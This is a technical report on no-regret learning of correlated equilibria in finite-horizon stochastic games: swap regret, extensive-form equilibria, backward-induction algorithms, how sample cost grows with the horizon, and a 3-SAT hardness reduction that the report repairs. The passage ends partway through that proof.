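# Learning correlated equilibria in finite-horizon stochastic games: no-regret algorithms and how their cost grows with the horizon

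## Stochastic games, regret and correlated equilibrium

A stochastic game, or Markov game, models several players who interact over a series of steps. At each step, the players observe a state and choose their actions simultaneously. Their joint action determines what each player earns and how likely each state is to come next. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. It becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, when there is only one player, and a one-shot game, the kind people draw as a payoff table, when there is only one state and one step.

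Players in a one-shot game can approximate a correlated equilibrium with an old and efficient method. Every player runs a learning algorithm that keeps its own regret low, and the empirical distribution of their joint actions is then close to a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through signals from a common source. No player needs to know the others' rewards or write down the whole game. It is much harder to determine whether a similar method works for a game of H steps, and how the resources it needs grow with H. The answer depends on fairly small differences in how one defines policies, equilibria and the resources being counted.

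### The game, its values and its policies

A finite-horizon stochastic game has m players, S states, at most A actions per player and a horizon of H steps. An episode is one complete play of H steps, and the game is played for K episodes. At step h, in state s, the players choose a joint action a. Player i receives a reward rᵢ(s, h, a) between 0 and 1, and the next state s′ is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on s, h and a. Rewards and transitions may change from step to step, so the same state can pose different problems at step 2 and step 5. A state together with its step is called a state-step pair, and there are SH such pairs.

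*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (Brown, 2022) studies this same model but restricts players to bandit feedback, so each player sees what its own action earned but not what its other actions would have earned.

Given a policy π for all the players, the value Vᵢ(π; s, h) is the total reward player i can expect from the pair (s, h) to the end of the episode. If π depends only on the current state and step, the values obey a recursion, which Golowich (2023), in *Computation and Learning of Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, gives under its usual name, the Bellman equation:

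Vᵢ(π; s, h) = E[ rᵢ(s, h, a) + Vᵢ(π; s′, h+1) ], with Vᵢ(π; s, H+1) = 0.

The recursion starts at the last step, where a value is the average immediate reward, and works back to step 1. Values at step h lie between 0 and H − h + 1. Learning is difficult because the value of an action at step 1 depends on what all the players do at steps 2 to H, and their behavior keeps changing while they learn.

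Much of the later theory depends on which type of policy is allowed. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and step, while a history-dependent policy may also use earlier states and actions. A joint policy prescribes actions for all the players and may correlate them, while under a product policy the players randomise independently. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes this difference using random seeds that each player's policy takes as input. The players all share one seed under a joint policy, but each has a separate seed under a product policy.

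If the other players follow a fixed Markov policy, even a correlated one, then player i faces a Markov decision process, so no history-dependent reply beats the best Markov reply (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*). This no longer holds when the others draw one of several Markov policies at the start of each episode. Their early moves then carry information about which policy they drew, and a player who remembers those moves can use it. For this reason, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, insist on allowing history-dependent deviations.

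### Regret and equilibrium in a one-shot game

Take a one-shot game in which player i earns uᵢ(a), between 0 and 1, and let the players repeat it for K rounds. Write aᵏ for the joint action in round k, aᵢᵏ for player i's part of it and a₋ᵢᵏ for everybody else's. Player i's regret is

Regretᵢ = max over actions b of Σₖ [ uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢᵏ) − uᵢ(aᵏ) ].

This is the extra reward from playing the single best action b in every round, with the other players' moves held as they were. Swap regret permits a finer revision of the past. It compares the record with what a function f would have earned, where f replaces each action by another (or by itself):

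SwapRegretᵢ = max over functions f of Σₖ [ uᵢ(f(aᵢᵏ), a₋ᵢᵏ) − uᵢ(aᵏ) ].

Blum and Mansour's *From External to Internal Regret* gives the example of an investor who should have bought Microsoft every time she bought IBM. Swap regret compares the learner's loss with what it would have been if a function f, chosen in hindsight, had replaced each action a with f(a). A constant f replaces every action with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than regret. The alternatives have to be this simple because no algorithm can compete with the best sequence of actions. Their textbook chapter *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* proves that for any algorithm, some sequence of losses produces a regret of at least K(1 − 1/A) against that sequence, which is nearly the maximum possible.

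In the matching equilibria, a mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player its own part. The distribution is an ε-correlated equilibrium (ε-CE) if no player can gain more than ε on average by applying some f to its recommendations. It is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium (ε-CCE) if no player can gain more than ε on average by committing to a fixed action before hearing its recommendation.

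The game of Chicken makes a good example. Two drivers each dare or give way. If both give way they get 6 each, if both dare they get 0, and if only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. Let the mediator choose with equal probability among "both give way", "only the first dares" and "only the second dares". A driver told to dare knows the other will give way, and 7 beats 6. A driver told to give way thinks the other equally likely to do either, and expects 4 from obeying against 3.5 from daring. Both obey, and each gets 5 on average. The coarse test also comes out right: committing in advance to either action yields 14/3. (With only two actions per player the exact versions of the two tests agree, because "always dare" changes nothing except the recommendation to give way. From three actions on they can differ.)

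The link from regret to equilibrium takes two lines to prove. Let D be the uniform distribution over the K joint actions that the players actually chose. For any f, the average gain of player i from applying f under D is

(1/K) Σₖ [ uᵢ(f(aᵢᵏ), a₋ᵢᵏ) − uᵢ(aᵏ) ] ≤ SwapRegretᵢ / K.

So if every player's swap regret is at most εK, D is an ε-CE. When f ranges only over constant functions, the same calculation shows that D is an ε-CCE if every player's regret is at most εK. The proof does not depend on how the players chose their actions.

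Blum and Mansour build an algorithm with low swap regret out of ordinary regret-minimising algorithms. A master algorithm runs A copies of such an algorithm, one for each action. In every round copy j outputs a distribution qⱼ over actions, and the master plays a distribution p that solves p = Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ. Such a p always exists because it is a stationary distribution of the Markov chain whose transition matrix has rows qⱼ. The master then assigns a share pⱼ of the round's loss to copy j. By the equation for p, drawing an action from p is the same as first drawing a copy j with probability pⱼ and then an action from qⱼ, so the copies' losses add up to the master's own loss. Copy j has low regret, so always choosing any one action f(j) instead of drawing from qⱼ would have reduced its loss only a little. Summing over j shows that, for every function f, the master would have gained little by replacing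 each action j with f(j).

Under bandit feedback the construction needs more care, because a copy may have to learn from an action to which it had itself given probability zero. Blum and Mansour still obtain an expected swap regret of order A√(AK log A). Dividing by K and setting the result equal to ε gives the number of rounds that Brown uses throughout:

B(ε) = O( A³ log A / ε² ).

Other algorithms reduce the A³ factor. Ito's algorithm, in *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret*, feeds each observation to only one randomly chosen copy. This reduces swap regret to order A√K in polynomial time, so about A²/ε² rounds are enough. The algorithm of Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, needs only A rounds up to logarithmic factors when ε is constant, but its bound grows exponentially in 1/ε. Brown's analysis works with any algorithm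 that has low swap regret, so a better one improves the powers of A in his bounds but not the dependence on H.

### Equilibria over several steps

For a stochastic game, write Vᵢ(π) for player i's value at the start of an episode. A joint policy π is an ε-CCE if, for every player i and every policy πᵢ′ that i could adopt alone,

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ≤ ε.

A Nash equilibrium is a CCE that is also a product policy. Requiring a product policy makes the problem much harder. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in one-shot games, and nobody knows of or expects a polynomial-time algorithm. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) recalls that learning one can also require a number of samples exponential in the number of players m, even in a one-shot game. Work on games with many players therefore aims at CCE and CE.

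Song et al. and Jin et al. both define a CE using strategy modifications. A modification φ takes the history, the current state and the action just recommended, and returns an action. A policy π is an ε-CE if no φ raises any player's value by more than ε.

All this assumes that a player hears each recommendation only on reaching the state it concerns. This timing characterizes an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), which Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced in 2008 for games in tree form. If the mediator instead gives each player a complete policy in advance, the corresponding notion is a normal-form correlated equilibrium, which is strictly more demanding. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example. Player 1 may stop and take 5/4, or continue to a second state, where the mediator picks with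 equal probability between an outcome worth 2 to player 1 and an outcome worth 1. Continuing is worth 3/2 on average, so a player who does not yet know the second recommendation continues, and the plan is an EFCE. A player who has seen the whole plan stops whenever it contains the outcome worth 1 and averages (2 + 5/4)/2 = 13/8, which is more than 3/2, so the plan is not a normal-form correlated equilibrium.

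Anagnostides and colleagues compute an equilibrium of the stronger kind with a centralised algorithm that requires knowledge of the game. It runs in time S(AH/ε)^O(m), which is polynomial in H for a fixed number of players. With many players, the problem is PPAD-hard even at H = 2 if recommendations are independent across states. The learning algorithms for stochastic games are designed to reach the weaker notions.

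Extensive-form definitions also differ on what happens after a player disobeys a recommendation. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) presents the standard definition, in which a player who disobeys receives no further recommendations. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) generalises this to a family of equilibria, indexed by how many times a player may disobey before the recommendations stop.

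Brown's EFCE is at the generous end of that family in that the recommendations never stop, but it restricts deviations to functions f(a, s, h) of the current recommendation, state and step, with no memory of anything earlier. The distribution D over policies is an ε-EFCE in Brown's sense if no such f raises any player's value by more than εH. If f is constant in a for each pair (s, h), it reproduces a fixed Markov policy, so every EFCE of this kind is also a CCE against deviations to Markov policies.

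In general, leaving out deviations that use memory would miss some profitable ones. Suppose a game has one state and two steps. Actions at step 1 don't affect rewards. At step 2, player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2's action, and player 2 always earns nothing. The mediator tosses a coin and recommends the result to player 1 at step 1 and to player 2 at step 2. At step 2, it recommends to player 1 the result of a separate, independent toss. Player 1 matches half the time under any function of its current recommendation, but it can match every time by remembering its recommendation from step 1 and playing that.

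Brown's algorithms avoid the problem by producing distributions in which recommendations are independent across state-step pairs, though the players' recommendations at any one pair may be correlated with each other. An episode visits each pair at most once, since the step always advances. So when player 1 arrives at (s, h), it learns nothing about what the others are about to do from its past recommendations or anyone's past actions, only from its current recommendation. A player considering a deviation therefore faces a Markov decision process whose states combine a game state and a recommendation. Such a process has an optimal policy without memory, which is a function f(a, s, h). History-dependent modifications gain nothing extra, and neither do deviations in the standard EFCE, where the player has even less information. Any of these distributions that passes Brown's test therefore also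 passes the CE test of Song and colleagues, up to the scale of ε. Independence does not prevent a player who reads the whole plan in advance from gaining by deviating, since the recommendations in the stop-or-continue example are already independent.

### Why the one-shot theorem does not carry over cheaply

One can formally apply the one-shot theorem to a stochastic game by treating each complete policy as a single action and each episode as a single round. Foster and colleagues state that a sequence of product policies then gives every player regret of at most εK over K episodes if and only if the uniform mixture of those policies is an ε-CCE.

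The problem is that each player has A^(SH) deterministic Markov policies to treat as actions, since a policy makes one of A choices at each of the SH state–step pairs. A toy game with S = 3, A = 2 and H = 4 has 2¹² = 4,096 policies per player. Suppose total rewards are divided by H so that they lie between 0 and 1. With N = 4,096 in place of A and ε = 0.1, the Blum–Mansour bound of N³ log N / ε² is then about 5.7 × 10¹³ episodes, ignoring constants. In general, the bound contains a factor of A^(3SH), so it grows exponentially with both the number of states and the horizon.

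History-dependent policies are far more numerous. If the toy game has two players, and a history records all past states and joint actions, a player may have to act in 3 + 36 + 432 + 5,184 = 5,655 situations, which gives 2 to the power 5,655 deterministic policies. The game can be redrawn as a tree so that algorithms for extensive-form games apply, but Brown notes that the tree must keep a separate copy of a state for each path that leads to it, so its size also grows exponentially with H.

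Running a separate learner at each state-step pair seems to need far fewer rounds, but the one-shot theorem does not bound how long all the learners take to settle together. The toy game would need 12 learners per player with two actions each, and for two actions A³ log A / ε² is only about 550 rounds at ε = 0.1. That figure does not account for future rewards, which each learner must count along with immediate ones and which depend on other learners that have not settled.

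### What "polynomial" measures

In this literature, an algorithm is efficient if its resource use is polynomial in S, A, H, m and 1/ε. A full table of the game lists rewards for up to A^m joint actions at every pair, which is ten billion entries per pair for ten players with ten actions each. An algorithm can therefore be polynomial in the size of the table and still useless for ten players. For this reason, Brown treats the game as an oracle that the players query by playing it, and Jin and colleagues emphasize that their algorithm's resource use depends on the largest individual action set instead of the product. When the number of players is fixed, a polynomial in the size of the table is also polynomial in S, A and H, so Foster and colleagues can use max{S, A, H, number of bits per entry} as the size of the game.

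Cost can mean either the number of episodes or computing time. Song and colleagues define sample complexity as the number of episodes the players need. Computing time is at least as large, because the episodes have to be played, but it can be much larger. Suppose a player could observe, after each episode, what every one of its N = A^(SH) policies would have earned. The standard exponential-weights algorithm would then bring average regret below ε in about log N / ε² rounds, which equals SH log A / ε² and is therefore polynomial. In the toy game at ε = 0.1, that is about 830 episodes, but a direct implementation updates N weights after each one. Dagan and colleagues' result for swap regret similarly requires (log N) to a power of roughly 1/ε rounds with full feedback, and work proportional to N in every round. A hardness theorem limits implementations that avoid this enumeration and still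 guarantee low regret against arbitrary opponents, even for very short horizons.

### Two conventions for ε

Brown allows a gain of εH over an episode, so his ε bounds the average gain per step. Song and colleagues, Jin and colleagues and Golowich keep the same rewards but let ε bound the gain over the whole episode. Others rescale the rewards so that a whole episode is worth at most about 1, which puts their ε on the same scale as Brown's even though H does not appear in the definition.

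| Source | Reward per step | Gain allowed | Same gain if rewards lie in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0 to 1 | εH | εH |
| Song and colleagues; Jin and colleagues; Golowich | 0 to 1 | ε | ε |
| Foster and colleagues | −1/H to 1/H | ε | εH/2 |
| Anagnostides and colleagues | 0 to 1/H | ε | εH |

Replacing ε with ε/H in one of Brown's bounds makes it comparable with a whole-episode bound. A bound of H^a/ε^b becomes H^(a+b)/ε^b, so one with 1/ε² gains a factor of H². Without this conversion, the exponents of H in the two papers' abstracts are not comparable.

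The conversion only multiplies a bound that is polynomial in 1/ε by a power of H, but it can turn a polynomial bound into an exponential one when 1/ε appears in an exponent. Dagan and colleagues' number of rounds is polynomial in log N, with an exponent of roughly 1/ε, when ε is a constant on the per-step scale. If ε is instead a constant limit on the gain over the whole episode, the exponent becomes roughly H/ε.

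## Backward induction when every state can be sampled

At step H, the last step of an episode, only immediate rewards matter, so every state is an ordinary one-shot game. Choosing an equilibrium of each game fixes each player's expected reward in that state. Adding these expected rewards to what the players earn at step H − 1 makes every state there a one-shot game as well. Backward induction repeats this until it reaches step 1.

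### From the last step to the first

Suppose the players know every reward and transition probability. Golowich gives the procedure for this case under the name CCE value iteration. Set Vᵢ(s, H+1) = 0 for all players and states. Then, for h = H, H − 1, …, 1 and for every state s:

1. Form the one-shot game in which the joint action a pays player i the amount Qᵢ(a) = rᵢ(s, h, a) + E[ Vᵢ(s′, h+1) ].
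2. Find an ε-CCE q of that game.
3. Store q as the joint policy at (s, h), and store the average of Qᵢ(a) under q as Vᵢ(s, h).

The stored policy is an εH-CCE of the whole game. The proof shows, going backwards, that no player can gain more than ε(H − h + 1) by deviating from the pair (s, h) onwards. At step H this is just the definition of an ε-CCE. Now suppose it holds at step h + 1, where the limit is ε(H − h), and let player i play some action b at (s, h) and do whatever it likes afterwards. Its later deviations add at most ε(H − h) to the stored values, and b itself gains at most ε in the one-shot game, so

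value of deviating ≤ E[ Qᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) ] + ε(H − h) ≤ Vᵢ(s, h) + ε + ε(H − h).

At step 1 the total is εH. (Golowich's notes give the intermediate limit as ε(H − h), which would be zero at the last step, but the final εH is right.) The same argument works for a CE with f(aᵢ) in place of b.

The induction needs a good equilibrium at every state, including states that players never visit when they follow their recommendations, because a deviation may lead there. Finding these equilibria takes little computation when the game is known. There are SH one-shot games to solve, and each is a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions. For a fixed number of players, the computation grows linearly with H.

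*Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (Kearns, Mansour and Singh, 2013; first presented in 2000) proved the same result for Nash equilibria before the recent work on learning. Its algorithm accepts any rule for choosing one Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, applies it at every pair, and returns a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. Different rules can lead to very different equilibria of the whole game. Excluding the time needed to apply the rule, the running time is linear in the horizon H and quadratic in the number of states S. A second algorithm in the paper removes the dependence on S by sampling a tree of possible futures, but its running time is exponential in H.

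### A two-step game with Chicken at the end

Take two players and two steps. At step 2 there are two possible states. One is the game of Chicken from the previous section, with payoffs (6, 6) if both give way, (2, 7) or (7, 2) if only one dares, and (0, 0) if both dare. The other is a quiet state that pays 3 to each player whatever they do. At step 1 each player either enters or stays out. Staying out pays 1 at once and entering pays nothing. The players reach Chicken only if both enter. (Dividing all payoffs by 7 would put them between 0 and 1.)

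Start with step 2. The correlated equilibrium from the previous section, with probability 1/3 on each of the three non-zero outcomes, is worth 5 to each player. Chicken also has a pure equilibrium in which the first player gives way and the second dares, worth 2 and 7. Each choice produces a different game at step 1:

| Choices at step 1 | Totals if Chicken is worth (5, 5) | Totals if Chicken is worth (2, 7) |
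|---|---|---|
| Both enter | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Only the first enters | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Only the second enters | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Neither enters | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

With the uniform equilibrium, entering together is stable because a player who backs out gets 4 instead of 5. Staying out together is also stable, because a player who enters alone gives up the 1 and still ends up in the quiet state. So an equilibrium must be chosen at step 1 too, and if the rule is to select the one with the larger total payoff, both players enter.

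If the players use the pure equilibrium at step 2, the first player gets 4 by staying out, whatever the second player does, and only 2 or 3 by entering. The first player therefore stays out, the second player's best reply is to stay out too, and they never reach Chicken. The second player likes this equilibrium best at step 2, but with it gets 4 in the whole game, less than the 5 it could have had.

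Both answers are exact equilibria of the two-step game, and backward induction finds one of them, depending on the selection rule. Finding the best equilibrium is harder, as Gan and Majumdar (2025) point out in *Value-Set Iteration*. An algorithm has to keep the whole set of achievable value pairs at each state, since the most useful pair depends on what happens earlier. Suppose we want to maximise the second player's total in this game. The first player enters only if Chicken is worth at least 4 to it. The best correlated equilibrium that meets this condition puts probability 7/13 on (2, 7), 4/13 on (6, 6) and 2/13 on (7, 2). It is worth exactly 4 to the first player and 77/13, or about 5.9, to the second. A selection rule based on Chicken alone would have no basis for choosing this equilibrium, because the threshold of 4 comes from the earlier step.

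Backward induction also depends on when players receive their recommendations, as the stop-or-continue example showed. The timing matters here too if staying out pays 1.5 immediately and 4.5 in total. A player who knows in advance that it will be told to give way at Chicken expects only 4 there, so it stays out.

Anagnostides and colleagues repair the induction by choosing at every pair a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium, in which a player's expected payoff from obeying is the same for every recommendation. In Chicken, the equilibrium in which each driver independently dares with probability 1/3 qualifies. It gives each driver an expected payoff of 14/3 after either recommendation, which is more than 4.5, so reading ahead no longer helps. To find such equilibria, their algorithm tries every combination of constant payoffs on a fine grid and solves a linear program for each, so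 the number of players appears in the exponent of its running time.

### Learning from noisy payoffs

A linear program over all joint actions is intractable with many players, and it needs transition probabilities that are unknown in most learning problems. Brown's sampled version of backward induction, BILL (backward-inductive local learning), avoids both problems. It assumes that the players can go to any pair (s, h) at any time, submit a joint action, and see their own rewards and the next state. Reinforcement-learning theorists call this access a generative model, or a simulator.

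At each pair, every player runs Blum and Mansour's swap-regret learner. The learner's payoff is the player's reward plus its value estimate for the next state, with the sum divided by H − h + 1 to keep it between 0 and 1. This payoff is noisy because the same joint action can lead to different next states. The standard result linking swap regret to correlated equilibrium assumed a fixed payoff table, so Brown first extends it to what he calls games with stochastic rewards. In each round of such a game, nature draws a payoff table θ from a fixed distribution, independently of that round's actions. Each player sees only its own payoff uᵢ(a, θ), and the noise may be correlated across players. A correlated equilibrium of the game is a correlated equilibrium of the average table θ̄.

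The learner controls its swap regret on the tables that nature actually drew, and the proof has to carry this over to θ̄. Fix a player and a swap function f. Let Xₖ be the difference between what f would have earned in round k on the drawn table and on the average table. These differences are not independent, since the players' actions respond to earlier noise. But given everything up to the choice of actions in round k, Xₖ has mean zero. The running sum is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far it can drift over K rounds:

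Pr( |X₁ + … + X_K| ≥ εK/4 ) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²K/32).

There are A^A swap functions to cover. If K is at least 32(A log A + log(8/ε))/ε², the right-hand side is at most ε/(4A^A), so with probability at least 1 − ε/4 none of them drifts by more than ε/4 per round. The rewards from f and from the unchanged actions can each be off by ε/4, which makes ε/2. The unlucky case adds at most another ε/4 to the expectation. So if the players run the learner until its expected swap regret on the drawn tables is ε/4 per round, the expected swap regret on θ̄ is at most

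ε/4 + ε/2 + ε/4 = ε.

Asking the learner for ε/4 instead of ε multiplies the number of rounds by 16. This is usually enough rounds for the martingale bound, because the learner already needs on the order of A³ log A/ε². The players need more rounds only when A is very small compared with log(1/ε), and then by a factor of at most order log(1/ε).

### Restarting the learner

This guarantee holds on average over the learners' random choices, so a single run may end up far from equilibrium. Backward induction also needs an accurate value from each pair, which one run may not give. In Chicken, one run could drift towards the outcome (2, 7) and the next towards (7, 2).

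Brown's Corollary 3.1 solves both problems by repetition. The players all restart their learners together every B(ε/8) rounds, for a total of

R = 2 log(5m/δ) / η²

runs, and they pool the joint actions from all of them. Here δ controls the probability of failure and η the accuracy of the value estimate. With two players, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, that is about 1,060 runs.

The restarts erase all memory, so the runs are independent. In each run, a player's average swap regret lies between 0 and 1 and has mean at most ε/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over R runs exceeds ε/2 + η/2 with probability at most δ/(5m), so with probability at least 1 − δ/5 none of the m players exceeds this bound. The swap regret of the pooled record is at most the sum over the runs, because it must use the same f for every run, while the sum can use a different f for each. The pooled record is therefore an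 (ε/2 + η/2)-CE, even if different runs settled near different equilibria.

The same inequality applies to rewards. With probability at least 1 − 2δ/5, every player's average reward is within η/2 of the expected reward of a run. With the same probability, this average is within η of what the player would earn if a mediator drew fresh joint actions from the pooled record. The induction requires the second bound because the final policy draws its recommendations from that record.

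### What BILL costs

BILL applies the restarted learners to every pair at step H, stores the pooled records and the average rewards, and moves back one step. The value estimates for step h + 1 are final before the players begin step h, so each learner faces a fixed game with noisy payoffs. BILL outputs a policy that draws the joint action at each pair from that pair's record, independently of all other pairs.

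The error analysis has one more term than before, since the stored values are now only estimates. At any pair,

regret ≤ local regret + 2 × error in the next step's values + regret from the next step on.

The factor 2 appears because the estimates can undervalue the states a deviation leads to and overvalue the states that obedience leads to. Let κ be the swap regret and η the value error at a single pair, both on the 0-to-1 scale. With j steps left, payoffs range up to j, so the pair contributes jκ and jη. The value errors add up to at most ηj(j+1)/2, and the regret at step 1 is at most

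κH(H+1)/2 + η(H−1)H(H+1)/3.

To keep this below εH, it is enough to take κ of order ε/H and η of order ε/H². Since 1/κ and 1/η are then polynomial in H and 1/ε, this gives Brown's Theorem 4, which states that BILL computes an ε-EFCE in time polynomial in m, A, S, H and 1/ε.

The exponents missing from the theorem follow from the bounds above. Each pair takes on the order of H⁴/ε² runs, and each run takes on the order of A³H²/ε² rounds. Over SH pairs, the total is about SA³H⁷/ε⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors. For the toy game of the previous section, with S = 3, A = 2, H = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 4 × 10⁹ samples, ignoring constants. Treating whole policies as actions took 5.7 × 10¹³ episodes. The gap is far wider at H = 8, with about 5 × 10¹¹ samples against 8 × 10²⁴ episodes.

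Later work greatly reduced the polynomial for the weaker goal of a CCE. Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, also finish each step before moving back to the previous one, but without restarts. In every round, each player tries each of its own actions once at every state while the others follow their current policies, then updates its policy by exponential weights. A bonus added to each value estimate accounts for uncertainty, and an analysis based on the variance of the payoffs keeps the power of H low. The algorithm needs about H⁴S(A₁ + … + A_m)/ε² samples, where Aᵢ is the number of player i's actions and ε bounds the gain from deviating over the whole episode. With ε defined this way, the estimate for BILL is SA³H¹¹/ε⁴. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order H⁴S·max Aᵢ/ε², so their result is optimal up to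 logarithmic factors when the number of players is fixed.

### When players have to play their way to a state

So computing an equilibrium does not take time exponential in H, and Daskalakis and colleagues call it "trivial" to compute a CCE in Markov policies when the game is known. The difficulty starts when the players cannot choose which state to sample and have to reach it from step 1.

Even with one player, random play may not reach the states that backward induction needs data about. Golowich describes a combination lock with states s₁ to s_H and two actions. At each state, one action leads to the next state and the other leads to a dead end. The only reward is 1, for the right action at s_H. With a simulator, trying both actions at every state takes 2H samples and reveals the right action at each one. A player that starts at s₁ and acts at random reaches s_H with probability 2^−(H−1),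 which for H = 21 is about once in a million episodes. If it then runs backward induction on the data it collected, it will almost certainly have no data about s_H, the only state with a reward.

A single player can get around this by remembering which actions led onwards, and will open the lock after at most about H failures. With several players, reaching a state also depends on the other players, whose behavior changes with their value estimates. In the two-step game, neither player can visit Chicken alone. While the first player values Chicken at 4.1, both can keep entering and learn more about it. If that estimate falls to 3.9, the first player stays out and neither player gets more data on Chicken, even if the new estimate is wrong. Under BILL, the players would sample Chicken again. They cannot do so in Brown's epoch scheme, which imitates BILL using only complete episodes.

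## Why low regret against arbitrary opponents is out of reach

In a one-shot game, low regret against arbitrary opponents is enough to bring the players to a correlated equilibrium, without their having to agree on what to sample or when to restart. If a polynomial-time learner had the same guarantee in a game of H steps, every player could use it, and nobody would need BILL's free access to states.

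### The adversarial MDP problem

A player whose opponents use fixed Markov policies faces a Markov decision process (MDP), but that MDP changes if the opponents change their policies between episodes. In the two-step game of the previous section, for instance, a change in the second player's policy affects both the transitions and the rewards that follow the first player's actions.

The adversarial MDP problem replaces the other players with an adversary, who picks new rewards and new transition probabilities for every episode. The learner plays the H steps and sees its own path and rewards. Its regret over K episodes is

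Regret = max over Markov policies π of Σₖ [ Vᵏ(π) − Vᵏ(πᵏ) ],

where Vᵏ is the value at the start of episode k under that episode's rewards and transitions, and πᵏ is the policy the learner used. Changing rewards alone do little harm. For fixed but unknown transitions, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, cite an algorithm with regret of order √(H³S²AK), up to logarithmic factors. The difficulty comes from the transitions.

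Brown's Theorem 2 concerns learners that do a polynomial amount of computation per episode. Unless NP ⊆ BPP, no such learner has regret of order K^(1−δ) · poly(S) for any constant δ > 0, even when the horizon is 3. (NP ⊆ BPP would mean that randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which hardly anyone believes. The theorem is printed with H > 3, but the abstract and the proof use 3.)

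Corollary 2.1 applies this to games. For horizons of at least 4, an algorithm that reaches an approximate CCE in polynomial time when all players run it cannot also have regret this low against arbitrary opponents. The game has one more step than the three-step MDP problem because the MDP adversary chooses the starting state, while a stochastic game draws it from a fixed distribution. The opponent therefore uses step 1 to send the learner to the state where the MDP problem starts. At each later step, the opponent's action determines how the learner's action is judged and where the learner goes next, so about 2S actions are enough for the opponent.

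### From a formula to a set of MDPs

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. An instance is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", whose three parts are called literals. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

Brown represents each variable as a state, in which action 1 means true and action 0 means false, and adds one extra state, "done". Each clause becomes six MDPs, one for every order of its literals. Each MDP starts at the variable of its first literal. If the learner's action makes that literal true, the learner receives a reward of 1 and moves to "done", where nothing further happens. Otherwise it receives no reward and moves to the variable of the second literal, and then, if it fails again, to the third. The total reward for an episode is therefore 1 if the learner satisfies the clause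 and 0 if it does not.

A satisfying assignment, played at every step, earns 1 in every MDP. The proof also requires the converse, that no policy earns 1 in every MDP if the formula is unsatisfiable. To argue this, Brown sorts the MDPs into six sets by the order of their literals and treats the policy as a single assignment within each set. Since no assignment satisfies the formula, each set would have to contain an MDP where the policy earns 0.

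### A policy that beats an unsatisfiable formula

This last step fails because a Markov policy may choose different actions in the same state at different steps, so it can treat a variable as true at step 1 and false at step 2. Sorting the literals numerically does not prevent this, since x₂ comes second in a clause on x₁, x₂ and x₃ but first in a clause on x₂, x₃ and x₄. This counterexample and the repair that follows are original to this report.

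One unsatisfiable formula has five variables and 20 clauses, two for each of the ten ways to choose three variables: "at least one of these is true" and "at least one of these is false". Any assignment violates a clause because it gives three of the five variables the same value. A policy that plays 1 in every state at step 1 and 0 in every state at step 2 satisfies an all-positive clause at step 1. In an all-negative clause, it fails at step 1 and succeeds at step 2. This holds for any order of the literals, so the policy earns 1 in all 120 of Brown's MDPs.

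The same thing happens with any formula whose clauses are each all-positive or all-negative, and satisfiability is NP-complete even for these formulas. Brown's stronger claim, that it is NP-hard to approximate the best average reward within a factor of 7/8 + ε, also relies on reading an assignment off the policy for one order of the literals.

### Forcing the copies to agree

The repair is to accept that a policy contains three copies of each variable and then penalise it if they differ. Let copy k of variable x be the action that the policy takes in state x at step k. Keep just one MDP per clause, in any fixed order, so that it reads copy 1 of its first variable, copy 2 of its second and copy 3 of its third. Then add three MDPs for every variable x, which encode the clauses

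- copy 1 is false or copy 2 is true;
- copy 2 is false or copy 3 is true;
- copy 3 is false or copy 1 is true.

All three hold only if the copies are equal. Each clause involves only two steps, so the learner spends the remaining step in an extra "wait" state, where its action has no effect. For example, in the third clause the learner sees x at step 1, waits at step 2 if it did not play 1, and sees x again at step 3.

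A formula with n variables and m clauses now gives N = m + 3n MDPs on n + 2 states. If the formula is satisfiable, playing a satisfying assignment at every step earns 1 in every MDP. If it is unsatisfiable, every deterministic Markov policy earns 0 in at least one MDP, so its average reward is at most 1 − 1/N. This is because if the policy's copies of each variable agree, they form an assignment, which must violate one of the original clauses. If the copies of some variable disagree, they violate one of the added clauses.

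Randomising does not help. An episode visits each state-step pair at most once, so a randomised Markov policy has the same expected reward as an average of deterministic ones. For the 20-clause formula there are 20 + 15 = 35 MDPs, and the best Markov policy has an average reward of 34/35 across them.

### Turning low regret into a solver

The gap is much smaller than Brown's constant 1/8, but it is large enough. Suppose that a polynomial-time learner has expected regret at most c·S^b·K^(1−δ), and that it plays some Markov policy in each episode. To decide whether a formula is satisfiable, draw one of the N MDPs uniformly at random before each episode, let the learner play it, and count the episodes in which it fails to earn 1. Choose K large enough that

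c·S^b·K^(1−δ) ≤ K/(8N) and K ≥ 4N².

The first condition amounts to K ≥ (8cN·S^b)^(1/δ), which is polynomial in N and S because b and δ are constants.

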